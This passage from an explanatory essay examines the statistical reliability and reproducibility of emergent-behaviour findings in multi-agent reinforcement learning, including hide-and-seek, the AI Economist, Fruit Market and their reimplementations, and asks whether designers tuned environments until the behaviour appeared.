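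Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, took ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random seeds and split them into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves looked like they came from different algorithms. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend reporting confidence intervals, the whole distribution of scores, and the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging.

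The first two recommendations suit these experiments well. The interquartile mean suits them less, because it is designed to compare algorithms without letting a few extreme scores decide the result. In a study of emergent behaviour, an extreme run may be the one that shows something new. Tolerated theft, for example, appeared in one run out of five, and a trimmed average could have removed it.

With very few runs, plotting each one is better than any summary, and Baker and colleagues did this for the stages of hide-and-seek. They also used more runs where results were noisier, with six for the test of building from a blueprint and three for the other transfer tests.

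### Which findings have other researchers reproduced?

Training again with a new seed tests whether a result depends on luck. An independent reimplementation also tests whether it depends on an unreported detail of the original code. The closest thing to an independent reimplementation of hide-and-seek is described in *SRL*. Its list of stages ends with ramp defence, so it supports the first four stages but not box surfing or the defence against it.

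Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, reproduced less than their title suggests. Because the agents could fly, the researchers replaced ramps with windows and doorways that hiders could block. They trained the hiders on four levels of increasing difficulty and rewarded them for closing each opening. The agents learned chasing and what the paper calls fort building, but closing openings is the main step in building a fort, so that behaviour was not emergent in the original study's sense. The paper also treats seekers flying through windows as equivalent to using a ramp.

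Kamal and colleagues report that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original. But the original figure is in episodes of 240 steps each, or six billion steps in total, so the gap is far larger than they claim. The easier levels and the direct reward probably explain much of it. In a comparison without the graded levels, hiders learned only to run away, but that training lasted just 3.3 million steps, or about 14,000 episodes of the original length. The physics exploits recurred in a new form, with fast-moving seekers sometimes passing through walls.

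In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the hide-and-seek environment in their Madrona engine, where it runs at more than 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, the 31.7 billion steps that the original agents needed to reach ramp defence would take about 4.6 hours to simulate, not counting the time to update the networks. This makes repeated training much more practical, but it is not evidence that agents go through the same stages in the rebuilt environment.

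*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) tests MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, on four other benchmarks: simple particle worlds, StarCraft, football and the card game Hanabi. MAPPO's good results support the general training method but provide no evidence about whether the shelter and ramp results can be reproduced. The paper also suggests that PPO had seemed weak in multi-agent games partly because researchers reused settings from single-agent work. A reproduction may therefore fail because of poor settings rather than a false original result.

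*AgentGarten* is not a reproduction of the original sequence either, because its agents started with a pretrained model's general knowledge.

*EconoJax* (Ponse, Plaat and colleagues, 2024) is the main reimplementation of Gather-Trade-Build. It has no map, and workers choose whether to collect a resource, turn resources into coins, or trade. A population of 100 trains in about 13 minutes. Across 15 training runs, taxes made the workers much more equal and slightly reduced total production. This reproduces, in a simpler economy with more workers, the trade-off between equality and productivity that Zheng and colleagues had presented as an emergent result.

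Ponse and colleagues also report realistic tax schedules. Neither result confirms the learned planner's lead over the Saez formula or the workers' habit of shifting income between years. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) describes EconoJax as a port of the AI Economist, but EconoJax has no map, so workers cannot compete for territory or block each other with houses. The value of money also differs slightly. Ponse and colleagues set the constant that controls how quickly extra coins lose value as a worker gets richer to 0.27, "mirroring" the original, which used 0.23 in its 2021 version. For a worker with 100 coins, this makes an extra coin worth about 17 per cent less than in that version.

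Gather-Trade-Build workers with separate networks varied in their behaviour about as much as workers that shared one. This fits the earlier explanation that differences in skill are enough to push workers into different jobs. It offers little evidence about the merchants in Fruit Market, who had the same skills as the farmers beside them.

Johanson and colleagues promised a public version of Fruit Market in the Melting Pot collection, and *Melting Pot 2.0* includes one, so other researchers can repeat the price experiments. The test in which farmers trade with strangers measures something else, so it does not confirm the supply and demand curves or the emergence of merchants.

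Researchers have checked findings from simpler worlds more thoroughly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the high prices among Q-learning sellers but disputed the explanation. Caftory and colleagues reproduced the Harvest orchard's collapse and recovery, but the recovery did not occur with PPO, so a reproduction should sometimes change the algorithm as well as the seed.

Faster simulation makes small samples harder to justify. According to *JaxMARL-BC*, the original AI Economist needed several days for experiments that EconoJax finishes in 15 minutes. At 13 minutes a run, the 59 successful runs needed for a 95 per cent lower bound would take less than 13 hours.

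### Did the designers tune the worlds until the behaviour appeared?

Even with all these runs, a sceptic could object that the designers kept adjusting their worlds until they got the behaviour they wanted. The history of the experiments partly supports this objection. Agents in the earliest version of Fruit Market did not trade, and the Trading Game needed a harsh penalty for darkness. Zheng and colleagues "roughly calibrated" skills and labour costs, partly so that workers would have to be strategic about earning income. Dharna and colleagues regard repairs such as the fence around the hide-and-seek arena as a normal part of building an environment.

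Luck is the easier part of the objection to answer. Suppose designers try 20 versions of a world with one run each, and each version has a 5 per cent chance of producing the behaviour by a fluke. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. Retraining agents in the chosen version with new seeds would expose most of these flukes.

Only changes to the environment's design can test whether the behaviour is general. Agents might trade under every new seed in the final version but not in any other plausible version. The Fruit Market ablations narrow the claim that learning agents discover trade to a claim that they do so under certain conditions, including a reason to keep some fruit and a ready-made way to exchange it. Johanson and colleagues set out to discover which features of an environment trade requires, so adjusting the environment was part of their research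 method.

Some variants of hide-and-seek show how narrow such conditions can be. In one, hiders earned extra reward for eating food while out of sight. Each piece disappeared when eaten, and another appeared somewhere in a square at the centre of the arena. To keep eating safely, the hiders had to build a shelter around the whole square.

| Side of the square, as a share of the arena's side | Result |
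|---|---|
| One sixth | Large shelter after 15 billion samples |
| One fifth | Large shelter after 45 billion samples |
| One quarter | Hiders ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves |

The large shelter no longer appeared when the square's side increased from a fifth to a quarter, which enlarges its area by only 56 per cent. Baker and colleagues reported all three rows, although a designer who wanted to demonstrate ambitious building could have published only the first two.

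In the variant where hiders protect food from seekers, the designers hoped the hiders would build a large fort covering as much food as possible. The hiders never did this, and instead pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not move, then trapped them there with boxes. Versions with different penalties for hiders near the walls led to much the same behaviour, although it took anywhere from 35 to 140 billion samples to appear.

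Such surprises are the best evidence against the objection that researchers tuned the environment to get their results, since nobody can deliberately tune for a strategy they have not imagined. OpenAI wrote that the main game had strategies "we did not know our environment supported". But researchers choose which surprises to publish, and readers rarely learn how many earlier versions failed. Ablations are also limited because they usually change one part of a working design at a time. They show what that design needs, but not how many different designs would also work.
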